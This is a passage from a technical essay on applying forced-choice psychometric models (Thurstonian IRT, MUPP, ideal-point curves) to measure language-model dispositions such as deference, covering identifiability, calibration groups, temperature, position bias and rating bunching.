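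All three models use dominance curves, so these results show only that a researcher who chooses the wrong rule may still get nearly the right scores. Furr and Fu also simulated data only from their own model. Speed may matter more in practice, because Thurstonian IRT took one or two seconds to estimate (without standard errors), while the other two models typically took more than half an hour.

### A statement about the middle

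The choice of curve matters most for statements that describe a middle position, such as "I disagree with users about as often as I agree". If θ is deference to users, language models at both ends of the trait should reject this statement, as with the earlier example about sometimes deferring to a manager.

We can compare the curves by writing the ideal-point model in terms of utility. For the unfolding curve that MUPP normally uses, the logit of the endorsement probability simplifies to

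logit(A) = −ατ − ln(eˣ + e⁻ˣ − 1), with x = α(θ − δ).

Far from the statement's position δ, this utility falls by about α for each further unit of distance. Its graph looks like a tent with a rounded top, while the graph for a dominance model is a straight line.

Suppose the statement about disagreeing has δ = 0, α = 1 and τ = −1, and is paired with "I check my work for mistakes", which every respondent would endorse with probability 0.6. The table shows the probability of picking the statement about disagreeing. The second column uses the ideal-point curve, which we assume is correct. The other columns show a dominance model's predictions after calibration on two different groups.

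| Respondent's deference | Ideal-point curve | Dominance, calibrated on a symmetric group | Dominance, calibrated only at θ = 0 and θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (θ = −2) | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Middling (θ = 0) | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| High (θ = 2) | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

In the symmetric group, where θ has a standard normal distribution, the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other. The dominance model therefore gives the statement a loading of zero, so the statement adds nothing to the model's estimates of deference. A researcher might discard it as a poor measure, although it distinguishes moderate respondents from extreme ones.

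The last column shows a more serious error. If the calibration group contains only middling and highly deferential language models, the dominance model fits them perfectly with a negative loading, so rejecting the statement raises the deference score. A new language model that hardly ever defers would also reject the statement, and its score would rise when it should fall. This could easily happen if a researcher calibrated a questionnaire on commercial assistants and then used it on a language model trained to argue.

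The ideal-point model avoids this error, although it needs other statements to settle which side of the middle a rejection came from.

Research on people suggests that the choice of curve can matter. *Estimating the Multidimensional Generalized Graded Unfolding Model with Covariates* cites earlier work in which an inappropriate curve led to unqualified job candidates being selected, weakened the relationship between scores and outcomes, or hid curved relationships. It also cites evidence that the unfolding model describes answers about personality and vocational interests better than dominance models do. Furr and Fu, however, consider dominance models generally adequate for personality. Part of the disagreement may come from the statements used, because a questionnaire written for a dominance model usually contains few statements about the middle of the trait range.

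Hontangas and colleagues also examined both curves, but to test whether traditional rank points are adequate. Their 2015 simulations found conditions in which rank points are usable when an ideal-point model generates the answers. A follow-up, *Traditional scores versus IRT estimates on forced-choice tests* (Hontangas, Leenen and colleagues, 2016), examined how far those results hold when a dominance model generates the answers. Neither study measures the error from fitting Thurstonian IRT to choices that follow the original MUPP.

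### Choosing a curve for language models

*Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs* explains that psychologists developed dominance models for abilities, where a more able person is more likely to answer any question correctly, and ideal-point models for attitudes. Language models' dispositions can resemble either abilities or attitudes, so the wording of each statement is a better guide to which model to use. An ideal-point model suits a statement that respondents could reject for two opposite reasons.

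| Statement | Who would reject it | Suitable curve |
|---|---|---|
| "I follow the user's plan even when I know a better one" | models low on deference | dominance |
| "I tell users when I think they are wrong" | models high on deference | dominance, negatively keyed |
| "I disagree with users about as often as I agree" | models at both ends | ideal point |
| "I object once and then do what the user asked" | models that never object and models that keep objecting | ideal point |
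| "Governments should regulate AI slightly more than they do now" | models that favour less regulation and models that favour much more | ideal point |

An ideal-point model can also handle many one-sided statements, like those in the military test. When α = 1 and the respondent is at least one unit below the statement, the slope of the utility stays between 1 and 1.16, so a dominance model with a loading near 1 would give similar predictions.

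Brown notes that the probability of choosing between ideal-point statements about different traits can have several peaks and valleys, which makes the more flexible model harder to estimate. A study of a few dozen language models may not have enough data to estimate it. In that case, leaving out statements that describe a middle level of a trait and using a dominance model would be simpler, although strongly worded statements can be harder to match on desirability.

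Choices between statements about the same trait may not reveal whether a moderate statement needs a dominance curve or an ideal-point curve. Brown shows this for an ideal-point model in which utility is −½(θ − δ)² plus a constant. The squared terms in θ cancel when one statement's utility is subtracted from the other's, so the difference is (δ₁ − δ₂)θ plus a constant, which is linear in θ, as in a dominance model. Presenting the moderate statement alone, many times, to language models whose deference the researcher has estimated from other statements is more informative. If agreement is highest in the middle of the deference range, the statement needs an ideal-point curve.

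## What can be estimated without correct answers

Thurstonian IRT and MUPP can place respondents relative to one another without the answer key that an ability test needs. They can therefore be used with a questionnaire about deference, which has no correct answers, but the researcher has to supply some information that the responses don't contain.

### Scoring choices without a key

For a questionnaire made of separate pairs, the binary Thurstonian model gives the probability of picking the first statement as

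P = Φ(c + β₁θa − β₂θb),

where c is the pair's standardized intercept and the βs are its slopes. To fit the model, a researcher looks for the values that make the observed answers most probable. The probability of all the answers together is the likelihood,

L = ∏ Pʸ(1 − P)¹⁻ʸ,

where y is the binary outcome, as before, and the product runs over every respondent and every pair. The likelihood contains choices, traits and item parameters. It has no term for the statement that a respondent ought to have picked.

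Suppose a language model must choose between two statements in each of 20 pairs, one about deference and one about some other trait, and neither choice is correct or incorrect. Every intercept is 0, every slope for deference is 0.8, and two models are average on all the other traits. Model X picks the deference statement in 18 pairs and model Y picks it in 10. The best-fitting θ for X satisfies Φ(0.8θ) = 0.9, so θ = 1.6, while the best-fitting θ for Y is 0. X therefore scores 1.6 higher than Y on deference.

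The slopes are also estimated from the choices. They are large if respondents who pick the deference statement in one pair tend to pick it in the others, and near zero for a pair whose choices are unrelated to the rest.

In an ability test, the key only determines which answers the researcher codes as 1. A forced-choice questionnaire's key works similarly, but it marks the choice that indicates more deference, not the better choice. So Bosnjakovic's aim of comparing developers' models on traits with no correct answers is reasonable in principle.

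### What the researcher has to supply

Several sets of parameters give identical probabilities, so the answers cannot be used to choose between them. The table shows four examples for a pair with intercept c and slopes of 0.8 and 0.6.

| Change to every respondent's traits | Change to the pair that cancels it | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to θa | lower c by 0.8 | giving trait a a mean of 0 |
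| Double θa | halve its slope to 0.4 | giving trait a a variance of 1 |
| Reverse the sign of θa | reverse the sign of its slope | deciding which statements are positively keyed |
| Replace θa and θb with their sum and their difference | use slopes of 0.1 for the sum and 0.7 for the difference | deciding which trait each statement measures |

As in the graded response model, the scale's zero and unit come from an assumed population of respondents, so a score of 0 is the average for that population.

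A researcher needs to fix the keying of only one statement per trait, because the answers then determine the keying of the others. If the researcher wrongly expected "I tell users when I think they are wrong" to be positively keyed for deference, its estimated discrimination would be negative, which would reveal the mistake. Okada and colleagues fix the sign of every discrimination in advance. This stops the scale from flipping, but a keying mistake could then show up only as a discrimination close to zero.

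Deciding which trait each statement measures requires the most judgement. Poor model fit can be evidence against an assignment, but someone chooses a trait name such as "deference" by reading the statements.

### Uniformly keyed blocks

The changes in the table apply to all respondents at once, so they don't affect comparisons between respondents. The problem is more serious if we can change one respondent's traits without changing any of their choice probabilities.

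Suppose two positively keyed statements both have a slope of 0.8, so the probability of picking the first is Φ(c + 0.8θa − 0.8θb). Adding 1 to both of the respondent's traits adds 0.8 and subtracts 0.8, so the probability stays the same. If the second statement is negatively keyed, the probability is Φ(c + 0.8θa + 0.8θb), and the same change adds 1.6 to the value inside Φ. With c = 0 and both traits initially at 0, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.95.

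If every pair in a questionnaire were uniformly keyed, the choices would contain no information about the average of a respondent's traits, and the estimate of that average would come entirely from the assumed population. With uncorrelated traits, the MAP method would give every respondent an average of exactly 0. All respondents would then have the same total score, which is the constraint Thurstonian IRT was meant to remove.

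We can work out how much this costs. Suppose a questionnaire reveals every difference between a respondent's k traits exactly, but nothing about their average, and every two traits correlate at r. The average then has a variance of r + (1 − r)/k across respondents, and all of that variance is lost. The highest possible reliability is

(1 − r)(k − 1)/k.

Bürkner and colleagues simulated questionnaires in blocks of three, with loadings between 0.65 and 0.95. The table compares their results with those from this formula when each trait appears in nine blocks.

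| Traits | Correlation between traits | Limit from differences alone | Simulated reliability, uniform keying | Simulated reliability, mixed keying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

The figures for three and five traits are averages over up to 100 simulated data sets of 2,000 respondents each. Each row for 30 traits comes from a single data set of 1,000 respondents. One result slightly exceeds the limit because the loadings within a block were not all equal, so the choices contained a little information about the average.

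The estimated correlations between traits support the same explanation. When the true correlations were 0, scores from uniformly keyed blocks had average correlations of −0.44 for three traits, −0.22 for five and −0.03 for 30, close to the −0.50, −0.25 and −0.03 that scores with a fixed total would give. Uniform keying does little harm with 30 uncorrelated traits because the average of so many traits barely differs between respondents.

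Longer questionnaires help only partly. With five traits that correlate at 0.3, tripling the number of blocks raises reliability from 0.56 to 0.73, but the typical error in a score is still 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 for mixed keying. Bürkner and colleagues conclude that uniformly keyed questionnaires with five traits or fewer are not accurate enough for comparing people. They are more positive about questionnaires with about 30 traits, which had a reliability of 0.91 in a simulation using correlations from a real occupational questionnaire.

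Mixed keying would solve the problem, but Bürkner and colleagues argue that it defeats the purpose of forced choice. A mixed pair usually combines a desirable statement with an undesirable one, so respondents can see which to pick, and the pair provides much less information than a simulation predicts. Negatively keyed statements also often contain negations, which make comparisons harder.

Okada and colleagues' statements illustrate the conflict. If we reverse neuroticism so that the high end of every trait is desirable, all 30 of their pairs are uniformly keyed. Two language models rated the statements' desirability from 1 to 9. The least desirable positively keyed statement, "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy", scored 6.45, and the most desirable negatively keyed one, "Don't talk a lot", scored 4.98. The statements in any mixed pair drawn from these 60 would therefore differ in desirability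 by at least 1.47, while the largest difference within a pair in the questionnaire is 0.18.

The later studies of graded preferences by Bürkner and by Lingel and colleagues suggest that uniform keying can sometimes work. But their best uniformly keyed designs pair items with different loadings, so a researcher needs accurate loadings before building the questionnaire.

None of this helps much with a study of only deference and agreeableness. For two traits, the limit is 0.50 if they are uncorrelated and 0.25 if they correlate at 0.5. Such a study needs some mixed pairs or some questions about single statements.

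### The origin of the utility scale

Even a questionnaire that measures every trait well does not give the utilities of its statements a natural zero. *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (Böckenholt, 2004) discusses this limit of comparative data, which Cattelan also pointed out, and presents three methods for dealing with it. Thurstone and Jones had already looked for a "rational origin" for subjective values in a 1957 paper, which Böckenholt cites in a later review, *Thurstonian-Based Analyses* (2007).

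One possible solution is to compare single options with bundles. Suppose a respondent's utilities are 0.5 for a kayak, 0.8 for a horse and 2.0 for a flat, and the utilities of gifts add up. The respondent usually prefers the flat to the kayak and horse together, because 2.0 is greater than 1.3. Adding 1 to all three utilities doesn't change the predicted choices between single gifts, but the bundle is now worth 3.3 and the flat 3.0, so the respondent should usually prefer the bundle. Choices that involve bundles can therefore determine the zero of the utility scale, provided that utilities add up. They may not add up if, for example, a second horse is worth less to the respondent than the first.

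Bundles make little sense for statements such as "I check my work for mistakes". A researcher could instead ask whether each statement describes the respondent at all, and place the zero where "yes" and "no" are equally likely. This brings back the yes-or-no questions that forced choice was meant to replace, along with their susceptibility to socially desirable responding. It also sets a zero for the utilities but not for the trait, because a respondent can find a mildly deferential statement accurate without being deferential overall.

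### Who the respondents are

Every score compares a respondent with some population, which the researcher has to define. This is fairly simple when 1,000 people answer a questionnaire, but harder when the respondents are a dozen language models.

If the 12 language models are the only respondents, there is too little data to estimate the item parameters. A questionnaire with five traits and 30 pairs has 100 parameters (30 intercepts, 60 slopes and ten correlations between traits) but yields only 360 binary answers. On some pairs, all 12 models may pick the same statement, and their choices would then put no upper limit on the size of the intercept. The zero point of each trait scale is also unstable, because if the 12 were a random sample from a larger population of language models, their average would typically be about 0.29 standard deviations from the population's.

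A researcher can easily get more answers by running each language model 100 times. But the 1,200 sets of answers are not equivalent to 1,200 respondents, because runs of the same language model resemble each other. For clustered data like this, the effective number of respondents is

N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per language model and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between language models. If ρ = 0.9, the 1,200 runs are worth about 13 independent respondents. Repeated runs are still useful for finding out whether a language model picks a statement 60 or 95 percent of the time. They make each language model's position more precise, but add little information about how language models differ from one another.

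Personas provide more variety. Okada and colleagues gave each of nine language models the same 50 synthetic personas. They drew the personas' intended trait levels from a distribution based on correlations between traits in people. A researcher can choose personas that cover the whole range of a trait, which makes the item parameters easier to estimate. However, those parameters describe how language models answer while playing a role. To score a language model's ordinary behaviour, the researcher would have to assume that the statements work the same way without a persona.

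The remaining option is to calibrate the statements on people, hold the item parameters fixed and use them to score language models. This works even for a single language model, whose score can be compared with those of the people in the calibration sample. As with MUPP, this assumes that the statements work the same way for language models as for people, which is doubtful for statements such as "Talk to a lot of different people at parties", from Okada and colleagues' questionnaire. Suppose a statement about trait a has a slope of 0.8, and something unrelated to the trait adds 0.5 to its appeal for language models. On a pair containing that statement, a language model at θ = 0 would answer like a person at θ = 0.5/0.8 = 0.63. If most statements about the trait had the same problem, every language model's score on it would be too high by about that much. Researchers could test the assumption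 by giving the same questionnaire to people and language models, as Okada and colleagues recommend for future work.

| Who the researcher calibrates on | What a score of 0 means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A dozen language models | average for those models | too few respondents |
| Repeated runs of those models | average for those models, weighted by their numbers of runs | little extra information about differences between models |
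| Language models playing personas | average for the chosen personas | parameters may apply only to role-play |
| People | average for the people in the sample | statements may work differently for language models |

The same language model can score high or low depending on the comparison group. Suppose a model is 1.5 standard deviations more deferential than the average person. Among assistants whose scores on the human scale have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, it scores 1.0. Among assistants with a mean of 1.8 and the same standard deviation, it scores −1.0. Its answers are the same in all three cases, so a claim that a language model is "highly deferential" is incomplete unless the researcher names the comparison group.

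The most practical way to compare a dozen language models with each other is probably to calibrate on personas and then score the models' ordinary answers with the same parameters. Any comparison between language models and people requires human data.

### Scales for options and scales for respondents

Some studies of language models fit a Thurstonian model without measuring a trait. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 percent. They presented pairs in both orders and fitted Thurstone's law separately to each language model's choices, giving every outcome its own mean and variance. They queried only some of the pairs, repeatedly refitting the Thurstonian model and picking new pairs whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities or few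 comparisons so far.

The result is a scale of outcomes for each language model. The language models have no position on it, just as the students in the Vienna survey had no position on the scale of universities. In Thurstonian IRT, an option's utility depends on both its average appeal (μ) and the respondent's trait (θ). With only one respondent, a researcher can estimate differences in total utility between options, but can't separate the effects of μ and θ. Suppose a language model strongly prefers helping with a user's plan to suggesting a better one. It may be unusually deferential (a high θ), or almost all language models may have the same preference (a difference in μ). A researcher would need data from other respondents to tell which explanation is right.

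Utilities from separate fits are also not directly comparable, since each fit has its own zero and unit. If an outcome has a utility of 3 for one language model and 2 for another, the first model may not prefer it more strongly. Mazeika and colleagues instead use cosine similarity to compare language models' full lists of utilities, and find that more capable models have more similar lists. Cosine similarity depends on the zero but not the unit. If each list is centred on its own average, it equals the Pearson correlation. Either way, it measures overall agreement rather than agreement about a particular trait.

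Another analysis by Mazeika and colleagues comes closer to placing language models on a trait. They estimated utilities for 150 policy proposals, both for language models and for more than 30 politicians and party averages that a language model simulated. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these sets of utilities differed most. The main direction separated left from right, and the language models clustered together. The analysis needed no keying in advance, but interpreting the direction afterwards relied on what people already know about the politicians.

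*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applied the same kind of utility model to one language model, GPT-5.1. A panel of 23 experts rated 48 educational principles, and Autenrieth wrote three scenarios for each: one that follows the principle, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it. GPT-5.1 compared all 10,296 pairs of the 144 scenarios ten times each. The estimated utilities run from −9.65, for portraying Western culture as superior, to 6.62, for automatically adapting material for learners with impaired vision.

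These numbers describe how the scenarios compare for GPT-5.1. We can't tell from them whether GPT-5.1 objects to cultural superiority more than other language models do, a limitation Autenrieth acknowledges. The size of the largest utility gaps is also uncertain. GPT-5.1 gave the same answer all ten times for 74 percent of pairs, and ten identical answers are likely whether the true probability of that answer is 0.97 or 0.9999. Under Thurstone's law, a probability of 0.9999 implies a utility gap about twice as large as 0.97 does.

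### Consistent answers and the intended trait

GPT-5.1's choices were highly consistent. Among 10,000 randomly chosen sets of three scenarios, only 22 contained a cycle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce cycles in about a quarter of the sets. The fitted utilities predicted the preferred scenario in 93 percent of pairs.

This is good evidence that one scale describes the choices well, but little evidence of what the scale measures. If a language model always picked the longer scenario, it would never produce a cycle, and a single scale measuring length would predict its choices perfectly. In Autenrieth's study, general desirability is a more plausible alternative explanation than length. Autenrieth included three versions of each principle partly to prevent desirability bias, but the lowest-ranked scenarios include sorting learners by cultural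 background and presenting society's problems as unsolvable. A language model could reject these without having any particular view of education.

The same problem affects trait scores. Suppose every deference statement in a questionnaire also sounds more polite than the statement it is paired with. Language models that tend to choose polite wording will consistently pick the deference statements, and the statistical model will fit well and give reliable scores. Renaming the trait from "deference" to "preference for polite wording" would not change the likelihood.

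To tell the two apart, a researcher needs evidence from outside the original set of answers. The researcher could write blunt statements about deference and polite statements about independence, then check whether the language models keep the same order. The researcher could also give the models real tasks in which the user proposes an inferior plan, and see whether higher-scoring models go along with it more often.

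A wrong assumption about the trait can also make a researcher too confident. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they have several imperfect tests for a disease but no gold standard (a test that shows for certain who is ill). They must infer each test's accuracy from how the tests' results agree. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, simulated five such tests, so they knew the true accuracy in advance.

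One model they fitted assumes that a single continuous trait explains why results agree among people with the same disease status. Each test has one loading b in each group, and the correlation between tests i and j must be

bᵢbⱼ / √((1 + bᵢ²)(1 + bⱼ²)).

The latent trait model therefore has to account for ten correlations with only five loadings. Cerullo and colleagues compared it with a model that estimates all ten correlations separately and one that sets them all to zero.

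The latent trait model performed acceptably when the simulated data had the structure it assumes. It performed much worse in a condition based on screening questionnaires for depression, one of which is a shortened version of another. The true correlations among ill people ranged from 0.10 to 0.65, in a pattern that a single trait cannot produce. For that condition, the table gives the sum of the typical errors in sensitivity (the share of ill people who test positive) and specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative). The ranges cover different prior assumptions.

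| Model | Error with 300 people, in percentage points | Error with 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Latent trait | 7.7 to 10.7 | 10.3 to 14.5 |
| All correlations zero | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| Separate correlations | 8.0 to 9.6 | 3.5 to 5.2 |

With ten times as much data, the other two models improved but the latent trait model got worse, because the extra data narrowed its 95 percent intervals around the wrong values. Those intervals should have contained the true values about 95 percent of the time, but with 3,000 people they did so less than half of the time. In another condition with irregular correlations and less sensitive tests, they did so between 53 and 69 percent of the time.

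Cerullo and colleagues estimated the accuracy of tests, not respondents' traits, so we can't apply these percentages to questionnaires. But the same thing could happen when some pairs of statements share something besides the trait, such as nearly identical wording. The risk is greater with language models than with people, because a researcher can easily collect thousands of runs and get very narrow intervals from a statistical model that is wrong. One safeguard is to refit the answers with a less restrictive model, such as one that lets the errors of similarly worded pairs correlate, and check whether the scores move outside their original intervals.

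## Whether language models' answers meet the assumptions

A researcher can fit Thurstonian IRT to any table of choices, even if a language model always picked the first option, but the scores are meaningful only if the answers roughly fit the statistical model's assumptions. Choices should vary randomly around stable utilities and depend on what the statements say. Graded answers should mark steps along a scale, and the trait should mean the same thing for every respondent. Language models' answers are often highly repeatable, but partly for reasons unrelated to the intended trait.

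### What is random in a choice

Sampling from a language model already follows a random utility model, as Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. Before each token (a word or part of a word), the language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce. Sampling then works as if the software added random noise to each logit and picked the token with the highest total. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls the size of the noise. For a language model that must answer A or B, the probability of A is

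P(A) = logistic((u_A − u_B)/τ),

where u_A and u_B are the two logits. If the logits differ by 0.5, the language model picks A 62 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 99 percent of the time at 0.1. At temperature 0 it always picks A, so repeated runs reveal which logit is larger but not by how much.

Thurstonian IRT can still apply at temperature 0, because its error term also covers differences between respondents that the trait doesn't explain. Two equally deferential language models may react differently to "I go along with what the person in charge wants", even at temperature 0. Among models with the same trait levels, a choice probability of 0.7 can therefore mean that each model picks the statement 70% of the time, that 70% of the models always pick it, or some mixture of the two.

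| What varies | What stays fixed | What a probability of 0.7 means |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | language model and wording | it picks the statement in 70% of repeated runs |
| Wordings | language model and meaning | it picks the statement in 70% of paraphrases |
| Language models | wording and trait levels | 70% of equally deferential language models pick the statement |

Calibration on many respondents who each answer once relies mainly on the last kind of variation. A design with a single run at temperature 0, like Bosnjakovic's, has no variation over samples.

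Temperature also affects trait scores. Suppose every pair has an intercept of 0 and a logistic slope of 0.8 for deference. A language model with θ = 1 picks the deference statement 69 percent of the time at temperature 1. Halving the temperature doubles the logit gap and raises the rate to 83 percent, which a researcher would interpret as θ = 2.

Using the same temperature for every language model doesn't fully solve this, because their logits differ in scale. Buchanan and Foster asked 12 language models to choose between pairs of investment portfolios, and estimated how much the logit gap changed per unit of difference in the portfolios' value. The estimate was 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B. If their answers to a questionnaire differed in the same way, a Thurstonian model with the same slopes for every language model would make Gemma look more extreme than Llama on every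 trait.

### What token probabilities add

With open-weight language models, a researcher can read the logits instead of estimating probabilities from repeated runs. This helps most when the answers are nearly unanimous. For example, Autenrieth's ten repetitions are too few to distinguish probabilities of 0.97 and 0.9999, which correspond to logit gaps of 3.5 and 9.2.

Buchanan and Foster could not get token probabilities from Anthropic's or OpenAI's APIs, so they sampled those companies' models repeatedly. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the permitted letters. Token probabilities reflect a language model's immediate answer, which may differ from the one it would give after reasoning.

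A probability estimated precisely for one prompt can also change greatly when the prompt is reworded. Buchanan and Foster presented the same kind of portfolio choice in three phrasings. Llama 3.1 8B's estimated risk aversion was 0.0091, 0.0002 and 0.0058 respectively, with standard errors of 0.0004 or less. For Gemma 4 31B, the three estimates lay between 0.0044 and 0.0050. A researcher who used only one phrasing could not have known which model's preference was more stable.

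### Choosing by position

Thurstonian IRT and MUPP assume that respondents choose a statement for its content. Buchanan and Foster tested this assumption by showing seven open-weight language models each pair of portfolios in both orders. If a language model picked the same slot both times, and therefore a different portfolio each time, they counted the choice as determined by position. Each row of the table covers 1,260 pairs.

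| Type of pair | Choices determined by position | Average strength of preference, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and less risk | 0% | 6.1 |
| One has a higher return but more risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| The two have equal estimated value for the language model | 42% | 1.8 |

In the last row, the rate ranged from 27 percent for Gemma 2 9B to 59 percent for Llama 3.1 70B.

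This is a problem for forced-choice questionnaires, because their designers deliberately pair statements that are about equally attractive. With such pairs, more of the choices may depend on position. Testing for position bias with easy questions would not reveal this.

The usual remedy for position bias is to show each pair in both orders and average the results. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show that this can make a position habit look like indifference. They gave nine language models 18 dilemmas, such as workplace trade-offs, that no law or rule settled. Each model answered each dilemma 20 times in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times, so it chose each side half of the time, as a model with no preference would on average. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the order changed, and chose the same side 93 percent of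 the time.

Adding a position term to the choice model shows why. Let g be a language model's preference for statement i over statement k, and let α be the advantage of being listed first, both in log-odds. The probability of choosing i is logistic(g + α) when i comes first and logistic(g − α) when it comes second. The table compares three values of α for the same preference, g = 1.

| Position habit α | P(i) when i is first | P(i) when i is second | Average |
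|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

A researcher who used the averages would wrongly conclude that the three language models differ in how strongly they prefer i, although they differ only in their position habits. On a questionnaire whose intercepts are all 0, the language model in the last row would score close to average on every trait.

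Averaging the log-odds avoids this. The average of g + α and g − α is g, whatever the size of α, and Buchanan and Foster correct their logits in this way. With sampled answers, the method fails if the language model always gives the same letter, because the estimated log-odds are then infinite. When α = 5, this would happen in about two out of three experiments with 20 runs in each order. The researcher would then know that the habit is strong but learn little about the preference.

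Won and colleagues counted a dilemma as position-locked if the language model's more frequent letter was the same in both orders. This can happen by chance. With 20 runs in each order, an indifferent language model splits its answers evenly in a given order about 18 percent of the time. When neither order is evenly split, the majority letters match half of the time, so the model appears locked on 0.82²/2, or about 34 percent, of dilemmas. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas and Opus on 11, which is more than chance would readily explain. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on nine, which could be chance.

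The habit depended heavily on the software Won and colleagues used to access each language model. Their index of commitment is 0 if a language model picks each side equally often on every dilemma, and 1 if it always picks the same side.

| Language model and access | Share of dilemmas locked | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, subscription command-line client | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Opus, programming interface | 0.39 | 0.66 |
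| Opus, programming interface with reasoning enabled | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek, client with a limited reasoning budget | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek, programming interface with reasoning enabled | 0.22 | 0.63 |

An audit that used only the first client would have described Opus as fairly neutral. Opus's commitment rose before Won and colleagues enabled reasoning, so reasoning does not explain most of the change. Even at maximum reasoning effort, Opus reasoned before only 18 percent of its answers. The instructions that come with a client may matter more. Adding an agent-style system prompt (standing instructions that precede the question) changed Opus's choice probabilities by 0.17 on average and Sonnet's by 0.13.

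Asking for reasoning does not reliably remove position bias either. When Buchanan and Foster told four small open-weight language models to explain their reasoning first, the position effect grew in all four and changed direction in one. In Llama 3.1 8B, it became about 15 times as large, while sensitivity to the portfolios' value increased only about fivefold.

Disagreements about which side to take are more trustworthy than differences in how strongly language models prefer the same side. A language model that always gives the same letter ends up at 0.5, so it cannot appear to take the opposite side from another. Won and colleagues counted only disagreements in which both language models were more than 0.1 from 0.5. These disagreements accounted for 73 to 88 percent of the measured distance between Grok-3 and each of five language models from other developers. The percentages are imprecise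 because there were only 18 dilemmas, but they are good evidence that some language models choose differently because of the dilemmas' content.

### The effect of a third option

An irrelevant option can affect a model's choices, as position can. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two and checked whether the odds between the original two changed. Their index is 1 if the odds stay the same. It averaged 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. Preferences were still rarely circular. Among sets of three portfolios in which two of the choices implied a ranking, the third choice agreed at least 96 percent of the time for every open-weight language model.

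A language model can thus rank options consistently even when the strength of its preferences depends on what else is on the list. This makes it risky to estimate a forced-choice questionnaire's parameters from pairs and then use them to score blocks of three. It also casts doubt on MUPP's assumption that a statement is equally easy to endorse whatever its partner. However, portfolios are not self-descriptions, and nobody has run the equivalent test on personality statements.

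### Ratings that bunch on a few numbers

A graded preference adds the assumption that respondents use the numbers as steps on a scale. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked five open-weight language models to rate political texts from 1 to 9. The ratings clustered on a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. The models favoured different numbers, and on one task their agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

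Such bunching can make thresholds in the graded response model equal. Suppose nobody answers 3, 4 or 5 on a seven-point scale. The probability of answering 3 or higher then equals the probability of answering 6 or higher, so the thresholds κ₂, κ₃, κ₄ and κ₅ must have the same value. The model requires them to be in increasing order, so the software may fail to find a solution, or a Bayesian prior may determine the spacing. Merging the empty categories with their neighbours solves this, but the scale then has four categories instead of seven and provides less information.

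Merging doesn't help if language models favour different numbers. The thresholds in the earlier example of a graded preference were −2, −1, −0.3, 0.3, 1 and 2. Suppose two language models prefer the right-hand statement equally strongly, but one always answers 6 and the other always answers 7. The scaled utility difference that best fits a series of 6s is 1.5. For a series of 7s, the fit keeps improving as the difference grows, and only the assumed population distribution keeps the trait scores finite. The two language models would therefore get different scores only because they use the numbers differently.

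Licht and colleagues tried two remedies. They first asked language models which of two texts was more extreme and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the answers, which gave better measurements than direct ratings. They also averaged the numbers on the scale, weighted by their token probabilities, and this did better still for language models they had not trained further. If a language model assigns a probability of 0.6 to 6 and 0.4 to 7, its rating is 6.4. Averaging helps less when a language model puts nearly all its probability on one number, as Llama 3.3 70B tended to do. A weighted average is also not an ordered category, so the researcher would need a measurement model for continuous answers.

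Licht and colleagues studied ratings of texts, so the amount of bunching may differ in a personality questionnaire, where respondents describe themselves. Before fitting anything, a researcher can check this by counting how often each language model uses each number.

### Stability over repeated runs and conversations

Studies disagree about whether language models give stable answers to questionnaires. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that answers varied greatly over repeated measurements and were strongly affected by changes in the input. Later studies found much more consistency when the input stayed the same. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), six language models played patients and completed a clinical questionnaire 50 times. For 30 percent of the combinations of question and condition, all 50 answers were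 identical. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models seven questionnaires five times in each of two languages and found high reliability for most of them.

High agreement between identical runs is weak evidence of a stable trait, since a language model that always answered 4 would agree with itself perfectly. Changing the circumstances is a more informative test. After a neutral conversation of nine exchanges, scores had drifted upwards in four out of five language models in the eating-disorder study. *Stable Personas* (2026) found that self-reported scores changed by 0.2 points or less on average between the sixth and eighteenth turns, but observers' ratings of the strongest personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the format of the persona prompt. A language model can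 therefore keep describing itself the same way while its behaviour in the conversation changes.

### The language of the questionnaire

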